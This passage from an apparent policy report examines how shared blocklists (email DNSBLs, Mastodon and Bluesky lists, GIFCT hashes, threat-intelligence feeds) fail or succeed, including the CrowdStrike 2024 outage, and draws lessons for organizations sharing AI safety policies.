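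The Open Relay Database (ORDB) caused the same failure more slowly. Its operators closed it in December 2006, and for 15 months lookups timed out, so mail servers that still made them worked normally. *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses* (Siles, 2008) reported that on 25 March 2008 it began to return "listed" for every address. *ORDB Returns False Positives on All Incoming Mail*, a notice from the software company Micro Focus to its customers, traced the rejected mail to administrators who had never removed the lookup. Many of them may not have known about it, since Siles found that many spam filters used ORDB by default. The damage was limited, though. Iverson, who tracked blocklists, called ORDB "a peripheral blacklist at best" and knew of no evidence that the large providers blamed by others had ever used it.

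A list can also fail without its maintainer doing anything. After blackholes.us closed, its servers' IP addresses passed to another company, which grew tired of the constant lookups. DShield's *Check your email servers* reports that the company apparently set up a server that answered every lookup with "listed".

A digital signature on each answer would have prevented this last failure, because the new company could not have signed as the old maintainer, but it would not have stopped Jared, because he controlled his own list.

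### Rules for operators, and a test for adopters

Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines, which an anti-spam research group agreed on, bind nobody. They tell an operator who closes a list never to list the whole internet, to give warning (preferably a month or more), and to keep the domain name registered indefinitely so that a later owner can't misuse it. They also describe two test addresses that show whether a list is working:

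| Test address | Working list | List that blocks everyone | Empty list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.2 | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| 127.0.0.1 | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

A mail server that regularly checks both test addresses can automatically stop using a broken list. The first test matters because at least one maintainer has removed every entry from a list, which lets spam through without producing any rejection messages.

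AI deployers could copy this test almost unchanged. Before a new version of a shared policy takes effect, the supermarket's system could try one request it must always refuse, such as a 16-year-old asking for vodka, and one it must always allow, such as an adult buying bread. If either result is wrong, the system would keep the old version. A guard model would need several cases of each kind, because its verdicts can change between identical runs. The test would catch a total failure but not a mistake in a single rule.

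Some operators doubt that adopters will notice anything short of blocking everyone. In CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), a list operator describes mail servers that kept looking up misspelled versions of his list's name. He tried long delays and pointed the lookups at servers that didn't exist, but nobody noticed. The only step left was to list every address. Lewis and Sergeant say adopters are responsible for understanding a list's policies before using it to make decisions. But they also observe that the tens of thousands of sites using a popular list monitor it poorly. A site can easily keep using a list after the employee who set it up has left.

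Under the guidelines, operators should also publish their criteria for listing and removal and keep a record, preferably public, of why each address is listed. They may hide details that would help spammers, such as the location of spam traps (email addresses that exist only to catch spam). Lewis and Sergeant warn that abusers may "game" a policy that is too explicit. An organization that shares an AI policy could likewise publish the rule and its reasons but withhold some of the messages it uses to test for evasion.

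List operators should answer removal requests within two days, and must answer within seven. For many lists, Lewis and Sergeant favour removing an address on request with no questions asked, since an automated list will soon detect a spammer again. This corrects false positives quickly, but it depends on spammers being easy to detect. It suits a list of machines that send spam much better than a list of communities that tolerate harassment, where a person has to judge each case.

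### Blocking a whole server on Mastodon

Mastodon is social-media software that anyone can install on a server. Its servers exchange posts with each other and with other compatible servers, forming a network called the fediverse that nobody governs as a whole. An administrator can't discipline a harasser on another server but can block that server entirely. The block cuts off all its users from the administrator's own and removes the follows between them, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

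An administrator quoted in Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* says trolls can have a new server running in 20 minutes. Blocking these servers one by one is therefore tedious. Since early 2023, Mastodon has let administrators upload a file to block hundreds of servers at a time, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023). Uploading a file copies a list, while separate tools such as FediBlockHole and FediCheck let administrators subscribe to lists by fetching them repeatedly.

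*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 (20%) published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons, most commonly spam, harassment and automated accounts. Of servers with 1,000 or more users, 45% published their blocklists, compared with 14% of those with fewer than 25. The paper also compared five widely shared lists, all of which drew on other servers' decisions, mostly without naming the servers.

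Zhang and colleagues then interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators, who disagreed about how much a wrongful block matters. One thought it caused at most "some temporary loss of communication", because somebody would complain and the moderator could undo the block. Another refused to apply "someone else's moral judgment" to a whole community. A third, who had a small server and no time to keep up, relied on automatic updates.

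Even critics of shared lists sometimes consulted them. Several participants wanted each block to have a better record of who added it, when and why, and whether it came from somebody else's list. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are. But the moderator with no time is in much the same position as a small AI deployer, who would find it easiest to subscribe to a policy but would have little time to review its updates.

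Gehl identifies three problems with lists that help explain these disputes. A list doesn't contain the criteria for being on it. It is binary, so a server is either on it or off it. It can also keep growing and spread from one adopter to the next.

Maintainers have found partial remedies, such as publishing their criteria in separate documents. One service, The Bad Space, compares blocklists from ten sources and gives each server a "heat rating", the share of those sources that block it. Each adopter chooses how high a rating justifies a block. The Bad Space also has an appeals form, and its members interview the server's administrator before they vote.

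IFTAS, the non-profit that maintains the CARIAD list, accepts appeals too. Its founder, Jaz-Michael King, told Gehl that errors are inevitable and that IFTAS has a duty to reverse them. But an administrator who downloaded the list and never subscribed to updates will keep blocking a server after IFTAS removes it.

AI policy files have these problems to different degrees. A guard-model prompt contains its criteria, and IBM's reply types allow more than yes or no, but an AI policy can grow as easily as a blocklist.

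### How a list can justify itself

For several of the shared Mastodon lists, a maintainer chooses a group of servers and lists any server that enough of them block. Seirdy (2023) warns in *My Fediverse blocklists* that such a list can become "a self-fulfilling point of no return", though the method seems fairer than relying on one person's opinion.

Suppose a maintainer counts the blocks of ten servers, and the threshold is four. An accusation goes round about a server called X.

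| What happens | Own decisions to block X | Blocks imported from the list | Total | Is X on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four administrators believe the accusation | 4 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Five others import the list | 4 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| The accusation proves false, and the first four unblock X | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

By the end, none of the five administrators who block X has ever looked at it. They block it because it is on the list, and their blocks keep it there. If they subscribe to the list, their blocks will disappear only when X leaves it. Four blocks are enough to keep X listed, so at least two of the five would have to make an exception first. If nobody had imported the list, X would have come off it as soon as one of the original four administrators unblocked it.

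The loop arises only if the maintainer counts servers that import the list. Raising the threshold to six would take X off the list, but it would also remove any server that only four or five administrators had independently found dangerous. It would be better to count only independent decisions, which requires a record of where each block came from. The moderators in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted such a record.

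Seirdy's main list draws on 27 other servers and generally requires 15 of them to agree. He may raise the threshold when one of these servers turns out to import most of its blocks from his list or from another source. In *Fediverse blocklists*, an earlier version of the page, the threshold was 11 of 20. Every entry must also be on the blocklist of the server he moderates, and he has reviewed that blocklist by hand. The administrator of a wrongly listed server therefore has to persuade only Seirdy, rather than a majority of the 27 servers.

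Seirdy has also recorded reasons and evidence for every new entry since early 2023. He publishes much of the evidence as "receipts", mostly links to archived posts, but shows the full record only to a small group because publishing it could lead to harassment. In July 2023 he realized that a slur he had cited against one server might have come from somebody reclaiming the word, a mistake nobody could have found without a recorded reason. He withdrew that receipt and moved the server to a list for contentious cases.

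Another episode shows the value of review. A maintainer known as Oliphant built his blocklists partly from that of an administrator who ran a single-user server and blocked anything to do with sex or romance for personal comfort. Some of these blocks reached Oliphant's broadest list, which other servers could import. The operator of one affected server objected that this could harm sex-positive queer communities, and Oliphant stopped producing the list. Seirdy had encouraged Oliphant to use the source and used it too, but Seirdy's threshold and review had kept the personal blocks off Seirdy's own list.

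Because the list has only one reviewer, it reflects his biases and updates wait until he has time. Outsiders can't check his sources because he doesn't name them. He tells administrators of larger servers not to import his lists blindly. To expose those who do, he includes fake entries such as `canary.tier0.example.com` and asks importers to delete or change them. If a large server's public blocklist still contains an unaltered fake entry, its moderators probably didn't read the instructions. The author of an AI policy could add a harmless dummy rule for the same purpose, though it would reveal careless adopters only if they published their files.

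Seirdy infers the loop by reasoning and doesn't count the servers affected. The same loop could arise with AI policies if organizations shared lists of banned users or unsafe tools and treated each other's bans as evidence. Rules about kinds of content are less likely to cause such a loop, unless maintainers start adding rules because many other organizations have adopted them.

### Who loses contact

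People who face a lot of harassment benefit most from blocklists, but they are also harmed by the lists' mistakes. The Nexus of Privacy quotes an administrator on the racist abuse that Black users would face without blocklists: "If these blocklists didn't exist, my server wouldn't have lasted a month." It also describes a celebrity's widely used Twitter blocklist that included many trans and Black people who had done nothing wrong. The celebrity had built on an earlier list with the same fault, which spread the error further. Independent trans artists who sold their work through social media reportedly saw their income drop to zero. This account is based on users' posts, not measurements.

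The same site points to 2025 research by Erika Melder, Ada Lerner and Michael Ann DeVito on the tension between protecting a community and mutual aid, in which people support each other directly. Someone who asks strangers for help with rent can lose potential donors when one server blocks another.

Software errors can have the same effect. In September 2023, a bug temporarily added dozens of servers to The Bad Space, including tech.lgbt and a server run by trans women, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *It’s possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*. Nobody knew at first that it was a bug, and after the experience with Twitter lists, many trans users took the listings seriously.

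Cautious blocklists leave some people unprotected. Garden Fence includes a server only if six of its seven sources agree, and its maintainers acknowledge that this leaves out servers an administrator might want to block. IFTAS warns that CARIAD, which draws on the blocklists of major servers, does not protect LGBTQ people and other marginalized groups. A shared AI policy limited to rules every participant agreed on could likewise omit the ones that a minority of users most need.

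### What a server block changes

*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) measured the effects of blocking in 214 cases from 2021 and 2022 in which one server blocked another. The study followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, all of which had previously replied to someone on the other side. It compared each account with a similar one that no block had affected, for 13 weeks before and after the block.

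Accounts on blocked servers became less active. The model's estimate for a typical account fell from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after, compared with 22.8 just after for a matched account. Activity on the blocking servers changed about as much as it did among the matched accounts. An administrator who blocks a server by mistake may therefore see no drop in activity on their own server that would prompt them to review the block.

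Colglazier and colleagues also scored posts for toxicity with an automated tool and found no measurable change on either side after a block. But the tool measured what people wrote, and administrators block servers mainly to change what their own users have to read.

The study excluded accounts affected by blocks on more than one day, because overlapping effects would have been hard to separate. It also predates Mastodon's import feature. Its results therefore show the effect of a single block. The effect is probably larger for users of a server on a popular list, because that server loses contact with many others.

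### Bluesky's most popular lists

On the social network Bluesky, individual users can subscribe to blocklists of accounts. Blocks and lists are public, so *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) could cover the whole network as of April 2025, when it had 34 million users and nearly 1.3 billion posts. The paper reports 39,589 blocklists, of which a quarter were empty and more than half had no subscribers.

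Users had blocked each other individually about 119 million times. Subscriptions to blocklists had created 16 billion blocks, although only 2.5% of users subscribed to any list. The 100 most popular lists accounted for 66.3% of subscribers, and just 79 people had created them. When one of those people adds an account to a list, every subscriber to that list automatically blocks the account.

The lists themselves were very different. Sokoto and colleagues compared every pair of active lists by dividing the number of accounts on both by the number on either. The result was 0.01 or less for 99.63% of pairs, partly because most lists are small, and only 82 pairs were identical. But most subscribers depend on a few dozen maintainers, so counting lists would give a misleading impression of variety. Counting published AI policies would be a similarly misleading way to judge how uniform AI deployments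 are becoming, unless one also counted how many systems load each policy.

The study doesn't measure how often the lists are wrong. Sokoto and colleagues suspect mistakes because 31.7% of listed users had never posted, and some of those were on lists meant to stop spam. That figure is not an error rate, because an account can be a nuisance without posting, for instance by following thousands of people. Users have also complained about wrongful listings.

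Bluesky's own removals provide a partial check on the lists' accuracy. Of the accounts Bluesky removed, 37.8% were on at least one list with subscribers, compared with about 9% of all users. The lists therefore identified offenders much better than chance, but missed most of the removed accounts.

Accuracy is hard to define for many lists. Six of the 15 most popular lists filter accounts by politics or ideology, with names such as "MAGA" or "Far right accounts". An account can fit the maintainer's description and still be one that a subscriber would have liked to read. Sokoto and colleagues trained a separate model to predict who was on each of 858 lists, and half of these models were highly accurate. This suggests that many maintainers apply consistent criteria, though those criteria may still be unfair.

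Bluesky users who were blocked by many people posted more and gained more likes and followers in the weeks afterward, and their posts became somewhat more toxic in total. The Mastodon result looks like the opposite, but a server block removes people's existing contacts, whereas most users who block someone on Bluesky weren't following that person anyway. Removing every follow that a Bluesky block overrides would cut the total number of follows by only 0.82%. Sokoto and colleagues suggest that blocking may itself attract attention or provoke supporters. A controversy could also cause both the blocks and the new followers, and the study's statistical adjustments might not fully account for this.

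### A list that only members can read

Anyone, including the people listed, can look up an address on a public email blocklist or read a Bluesky list. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism keeps its list closed. Just Security describes the forum as an industry-led effort launched by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Its members share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist and violent extremist images, videos and documents.

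The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) explains that nobody can recreate the original material from a hash. Its database holds two types of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash also matches files that look similar. When an upload matches a hash, the platform decides what to do under its own policies (GIFCT, 2026).

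Secrecy makes evasion harder because somebody who wants to spread an extremist video can't search the database and has to post altered versions until one stays up. But journalists and human-rights groups can't search it either. If a member mistakenly adds the hash of their footage of an attack, copies may disappear from several platforms, and they may never learn why.

The legal scholar evelyn douek sees the database as part of "the rise of content cartels", her term for arrangements in which large platforms coordinate what to remove. She grants that sharing speeds up the response to threats that cross platforms and gives smaller companies access to technology they might lack. But outsiders don't know what is in the database, and people affected by mistakes have no remedy.

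By 2020 the database covered about 250,000 distinct images and 50,000 distinct videos. According to douek, 72% of it fell under "glorification" of terrorism, a category without a clear definition. Statewatch's *The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* says the forum makes some of the most consequential decisions about online speech without public scrutiny. In Just Security's view, the forum's first transparency report did too little to address such concerns.

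The forum has responded by adding checks while keeping the database closed. GIFCT (2022) describes procedures for handling inaccuracies and a first review of sampled hashes to test their quality. Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre, later recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy, and VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* notes that the forum planned to implement them during 2025. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits hash-sharing groups with consulting civil society and reporting regularly, but calls for continuous human rights checks.

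Each member of the forum decides for itself what to do about a match, so a shared hash need not lead to the same result everywhere. This is a safeguard at a company with enough reviewers, but a small platform may delete whatever matches, because it joined to avoid reviewing such material itself.

Publishing the hashes would not be enough for outsiders to find and correct mistakes. Nobody can turn a hash back into a picture, so an auditor couldn't tell whether it came from a beheading video or a news report. The auditor would also need the original files, or at least a record of what each one showed and why a member added it. AI companies that exchanged hashes of dangerous prompts or images would have the same problem. They could keep the material from adversaries, but someone outside the group would have to see the originals to find the mistakes.

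## Sharing cyber-threat intelligence

Security teams also have to choose between keeping a list from adversaries and letting outsiders check it. They exchange cyber-threat intelligence, which is information about attackers that helps other organizations detect or block them. It includes detection rules and lists of names. It has had a common format since 2012, so it is a useful test of whether agreeing on a format leads organizations to agree on what goes into it.

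### Indicators, STIX and feeds

The basic unit of exchange is an indicator, a sign that an attack is under way or has succeeded. It may be the address of a server that controls infected computers, a URL that delivers malware, or the hash of a malicious file. It can also be a detection rule, which describes a pattern in network traffic or a file and can therefore catch attacks whose addresses and hashes are not on any list.

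The best-established format for indicators is STIX, short for Structured Threat Information Expression. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, credit it to the US Department of Homeland Security and MITRE, a non-profit research organization. A shortened indicator in the current version, STIX 2, could look like this:

```
{ "type": "indicator",
  "name": "Server controlling infected computers",
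  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '192.0.2.44']",
  "valid_from":  "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 80 }
```

Software looks for anything that matches the pattern, and starts and stops looking on the given dates. STIX also has objects for attacker groups, their methods, their campaigns and the links between them. A producer who fills these in can explain why an address is on the list. Email and Mastodon blocklists often lack such explanations.

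The producer uploads the file to a shared server. Other organizations' software fetches it, usually through a companion protocol called TAXII, and can turn the indicators into firewall rules. Organizations can also subscribe to a continuing supply of indicators, called a feed. Some feeds publish a complete current list, so an entry the maintainer deletes disappears from the adopter's copy at the next update. Others send only new entries, so each adopter has to decide when to drop the old ones.

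Many producers also want to limit who sees an item. They use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams:

| Label | Who may see the item |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it |
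| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A handbook from Packt describes the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) as a protocol for people more than for automated systems. Like robots.txt, TLP labels express the producer's wishes and rely on recipients to respect them. Organizations that share AI policies could put such labels on the test cases they don't want to publish.

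### How little the feeds overlap

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 study by Li, Dunn and colleagues, tested whether feeds that claim to list the same kind of attacker contain many of the same entries. The researchers collected data every hour from 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They sorted the address feeds into six categories, such as spam and botnets (networks of infected computers).

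In four of the categories, more than 97% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The figure was lower for computers that try to guess passwords (88%) and for scanners, which probe the internet for machines to attack (73%). The researchers found a similar pattern in data from 2016.

Low overlap could mean that each feed covers a different part of a very large problem, or that many entries are wrong. To measure how much the feeds missed, Li and colleagues used a "telescope", a block of over 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably a scanner. Over three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and the scanner feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds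 listed only about 10%.

The feeds also contained obvious mistakes. Twenty-one of the 47 feeds listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. Twelve feeds listed addresses reserved for purposes such as private networks, which should never appear on the public internet. A company that automatically blocked everything on such a feed could cut its staff off from everyday tools. Larger feeds weren't reliably more accurate than small ones, so an adopter can't judge a feed's quality by its size.

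Paying more doesn't solve the coverage problem either. The most expensive vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and forbid customers to pass on the data, which had kept researchers out. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, got access because one of them interned at a company that subscribed to two market leaders. They compared the indicators each vendor had published from 2013 to 2018 on 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. On average, 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of IP addresses and 4.0% of domain names appeared in both vendors' data. The highest overlap for any single group was 21%, for IP addresses.

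Even finding the 22 groups took work, because vendors invent their own names for them. One company may call a group Deep Panda while another calls it APT19. The researchers had to match the names using an independent expert's list, and could link only about 30% of all indicators to a group on that list.

When both vendors reported an indicator, one reported it on average more than a month after the other. That average comes from only 44 shared indicators from late 2018, so it is much weaker evidence than the low overlap. An overlap percentage also needs a stated base, because the same 44 indicators were 13% of one vendor's total in that period but 1.3% of the other's, which was ten times as large.

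In 14 interviews with security professionals, Bouwman and colleagues found that customers seemed fairly untroubled by missing indicators and cared more about saving their analysts' time. They liked small, selective feeds because these raised fewer false alarms. One manager described phoning a customer at two in the morning about a critical alert that turned out to be a false positive. An attack that a feed misses triggers no alert, so the customers' preference is understandable even if it leaves them less safe.

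### What the common format didn't settle

Jin and colleagues studied the STIX format itself. They started from 84 services connected with it, dropped those that were closed, unreachable or didn't publish data, and collected everything from the remaining ten between October 2014 and April 2023. Removing duplicates left about 6.4 million objects. They examined how many objects organizations shared, how quickly, on what subjects and how accurately.

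The feeds listed URLs much faster than malware. About 72% of URLs appeared in the feeds no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks files and links with dozens of security products. Only two sources listed the first known sample of WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, and they did so 96 and 109 days after it reached VirusTotal. They listed later variants after 30 and 50 days on average.

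Producers used very little of what STIX offers. Malware signatures and URLs made up more than 90% of the data. Only 0.09% of indicators carried a detection rule that software could apply directly. More than half of the indicator objects described the threat in ordinary prose, so a person still had to read them. Of the data on attacker groups, 19% contained incorrect information. Valid STIX files can therefore be of little use to the software that loads them.

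This is partly because writing a rule or identifying an attacker takes expertise, whereas a program can export a list of hashes. The format also doesn't specify what many entries mean. Li and colleagues found many addresses labelled only "malicious" or "suspicious", and observed that standards such as STIX mainly specify how to record data. Even "scanner" can mean a computer that checks which ports are open or one that tries to break in through them. An adopter might want to log the first but block the second.

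Many analysts don't use the format at all when they share intelligence. In a survey that the security company Pulsedive published as *Sharing, Compared Part 3*, respondents most often shared it in forms such as PDFs, plain text, spreadsheets and blog posts. Fewer than 40% used any given specialized format.

AI policy schemas are likely to have the same problem. Most authors may skip the field that takes the most expertise to fill in. The STIX data suggest that organizations can share a format for years without becoming alike, but also that a format won't give small deployers good rules.

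Although feeds vary, a few sources can supply most of the data. Two sources supplied about 90% of the older STIX data that Jin and colleagues collected, and one supplied over 80% of the newer data that came through TAXII. Feeds can also overlap. In Li and colleagues' data, 93% of the addresses in a small feed of password-guessers also appeared in a much larger one, which had been first to report 88% of the addresses they had in common. This doesn't prove that the small feed copied the larger one, but an adopter who saw an address on both could easily take that as independent confirmation. Administrators on Mastodon may do the same when servers import each other's blocks.

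### How communities limit bad entries

Maintainers and adopters have three common ways to limit mistakes. The first is a list of known-good items that must never be blocked. Li and colleagues built one to measure accuracy, using the addresses of about 12,000 consistently popular websites and five companies that deliver content for many others. A maintainer could run the same comparison before publishing. MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat data, includes "warninglists" that alert users when an indicator matches a well-known harmless service.

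Known-good lists have a drawback, because attackers also use well-known services. Google's public DNS server at 8.8.8.8 answers queries from both malware and ordinary browsers, and criminals host files with the same content delivery companies as legitimate websites. Exempting these services prevents disruption but also helps attackers avoid detection. A published list of requests that an AI system must always answer would have the same weakness, because attackers might learn to phrase their own requests to resemble those on the list.

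The second method is to collect sightings, which are reports from other organizations that they have seen the indicator. MISP users can also report that an indicator was a false positive or has expired. Sightings give a maintainer evidence from many networks, but only if the reporters observed the indicator themselves rather than finding it on a list.

The third is an expiry date. An address used in an attack in March may belong to a harmless customer of the same internet provider by June. Feeds that Li and colleagues studied kept addresses for very different periods: one for 30 days, another for 90, while a third kept over 99% of its entries for the whole period of nearly eight months. File hashes don't need to expire, because a malicious file never becomes harmless. Similarly, some AI policy rules should expire and others shouldn't. A rule that blocks a particular jailbreak phrase will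 lose its value once attackers stop using the phrase, and may only cause false positives after that, but a rule against helping minors buy alcohol should stay until someone decides to change it.

Strict checking can also remove the most useful entries. In 2020, more than 4,000 volunteers joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share information about criminals exploiting the pandemic. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues tracked the domains members submitted and the blocklist the coalition published. To keep out mistakes, the coalition automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal and set a high threshold.

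This kept false positives low, but many of the members' submissions never reached the list. According to *Helping hands*, only 1.4–3.6% of the domains on it were related to COVID-19, and most of the rest were ordinary threats such as phishing sites, which other defences already handled. Existing detection services had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The coalition was therefore most useful for COVID-19 domains, its original subject, but the check had left few of them on the list. A community that accepted new AI rules only when they matched the outputs of existing guard models would have the same problem, because it would reject rules against harms that those models miss.

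### Attackers who watch the lists

Attackers who find their server on a list know to switch to another one. Bouwman and colleagues report that vendors of paid intelligence usually vet their customers to prevent this. They also quote Vincenzo Iozzo of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that when attackers are detected on one machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped". If he is right, sharing indicators hurts attackers even when they can read them, because they have to pay for new servers. But different vendors' indicators overlap very little, so it is doubtful that one detection exposes all of an attacker's infrastructure.

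The clearest evidence that attackers check blocklists comes from email. In *Revealing Botnet Membership Using DNSBL Counter-Intelligence* (2006), Ramachandran, Feamster and Dagon examined 45 days of lookups at a copy of a well-known blocklist. A normal mail server looks up the computers that send it mail, and is looked up when it sends mail itself. Some computers looked up many addresses but were hardly ever looked up, which suggested that they were checking whether the spammers' own machines were on the list. Some of the computers doing the checking were themselves infected. The researchers proposed using these lookups to find more of the botnet.

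It is harder to show that attackers change their infrastructure because it has been listed. Many spam domains are active for only a day, and Jin and colleagues cite research that over half of malware samples are too. Attackers who move that quickly don't need to check whether a feed has listed them. But in Li and colleagues' study, three malware feeds shared more than 40% of their addresses with their own versions from two years earlier, so either some attackers keep the same addresses or the maintainers don't remove old entries.

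Attackers can easily replace an address or alter a file, but changing their methods takes more effort. This helps explain why many organizations say they value descriptions of methods more than simple indicators, although threat feeds contain few such descriptions. Similarly, publishing an AI policy that lists forbidden phrases shows people which words to avoid. A rule that describes the harm itself reveals less, provided the guard model can recognise that harm when it is worded differently.

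### A government programme that depended on a few contributors

The US government tried to get companies and agencies to share indicators with everyone at once. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, after a law passed the year before required such a system. Joining is free and voluntary. A participant signs an agreement and connects its own server, which then sends and receives indicators in real time. These figures come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

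| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, participation in AIS fell by more than half and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The two declines had different causes. Half the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth. Only 15 more participants left in 2022, but the number of indicators fell sharply because one federal agency stopped sharing the roughly 9 million it had been supplying. The inspector general's earlier report, covered in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, attributed the agency's withdrawal to unspecified security concerns about moving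 data from its own system to AIS.

The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. The cybersecurity agency stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 and gave no explanation. It had planned an online marketplace to attract contributors but never launched it. One major organization learned of AIS only through its own research. The Record reports that the agency couldn't say how much the programme cost because it had kept no separate accounts for it.

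The recovery in 2024 was mostly due to one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and contributed 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, AIS would have shared roughly 2 million indicators that year. DHS OIG warned that the programme was relying too heavily on one partner, and the events of 2022 had already shown what could happen if such a partner left.

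None of these figures shows whether AIS prevented attacks. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views and heard back from ten, all private organizations. Those interviewed called it useful and effective, but participants who respond are probably more satisfied than those who don't. The count of indicators is even less informative, since a hundred good detection rules could be more useful than a million outdated addresses. A public library of AI policies could instead record how often adopters report a mistake in each file.

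### Legal protection and trust

A company that shares an indicator takes legal risks. The data might identify a customer, a competitor might call the exchange collusion, or a court might order the company to hand over what it told the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by protecting companies that share under its terms from liability and antitrust claims, and by exempting the information from disclosure laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't needed to describe the threat. Recent inspectors' reviews found no violations of that rule.

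The law was written to last ten years and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods:

- A stopgap spending law revived it until 30 January 2026.
- A further renewal in February, described in Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), covered the earlier lapse retroactively and ran until the end of September.
- Another stopgap, reported in Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), moved the date to 11 December 2026.

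On 8 December, three days before that deadline, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Both parties and the Trump administration support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over online speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

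The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than feared. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less without the protections. But in October 2026 Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, said he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Unlike established members, which already have contracts and habits, a newcomer has to persuade its lawyers first.

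Legal protection also isn't enough to make organizations share. AIS lost more than half its participants while the law was fully in force. Companies may prefer to give information to people they know. Ashdown, who studied cooperation between companies and governments, stresses personal trust and finds that much of the cooperation is informal. The head of a threat-intelligence team at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that other companies in the sector often passed on information before the paid vendors did. Money can also discourage sharing. Jesus, Bains and Chang point out in *Sharing Is Caring* that most feeds come from specialized businesses with a commercial interest in not releasing their findings to everyone quickly.

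Much of this would apply to AI companies. A developer that shares the cases its safeguards missed gives competitors, journalists and plaintiffs a list of its failures. The 2015 law covers threats to computer systems, so it might protect a rule that detects attempts to hijack an AI agent, but probably not one on alcohol or eating disorders. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add others, such as one for distillation attacks. In these attacks, someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Sharing finished rules is legally easier than sharing the failures behind them, but an adopter who receives only the rules can't see the evidence for them.

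### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The mistakes described so far were wrong entries that affected particular websites or networks. On 19 July 2024, a faulty rule update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches a computer for signs of attack, and one of its components runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to its customers' computers several times a day, separately from new versions of the program.

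The company explained the failure in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), which it published that August:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse a channel through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. The tests, and the first rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "accept anything". The program therefore never tried to read the missing value.
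3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules of this type. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. A validator checked the new rules against the definition. Since the definition had 21 fields, they passed.
5. Customers' computers loaded the rules, tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but many that had crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was disproportionately large because airlines, hospitals and banks were among those affected.

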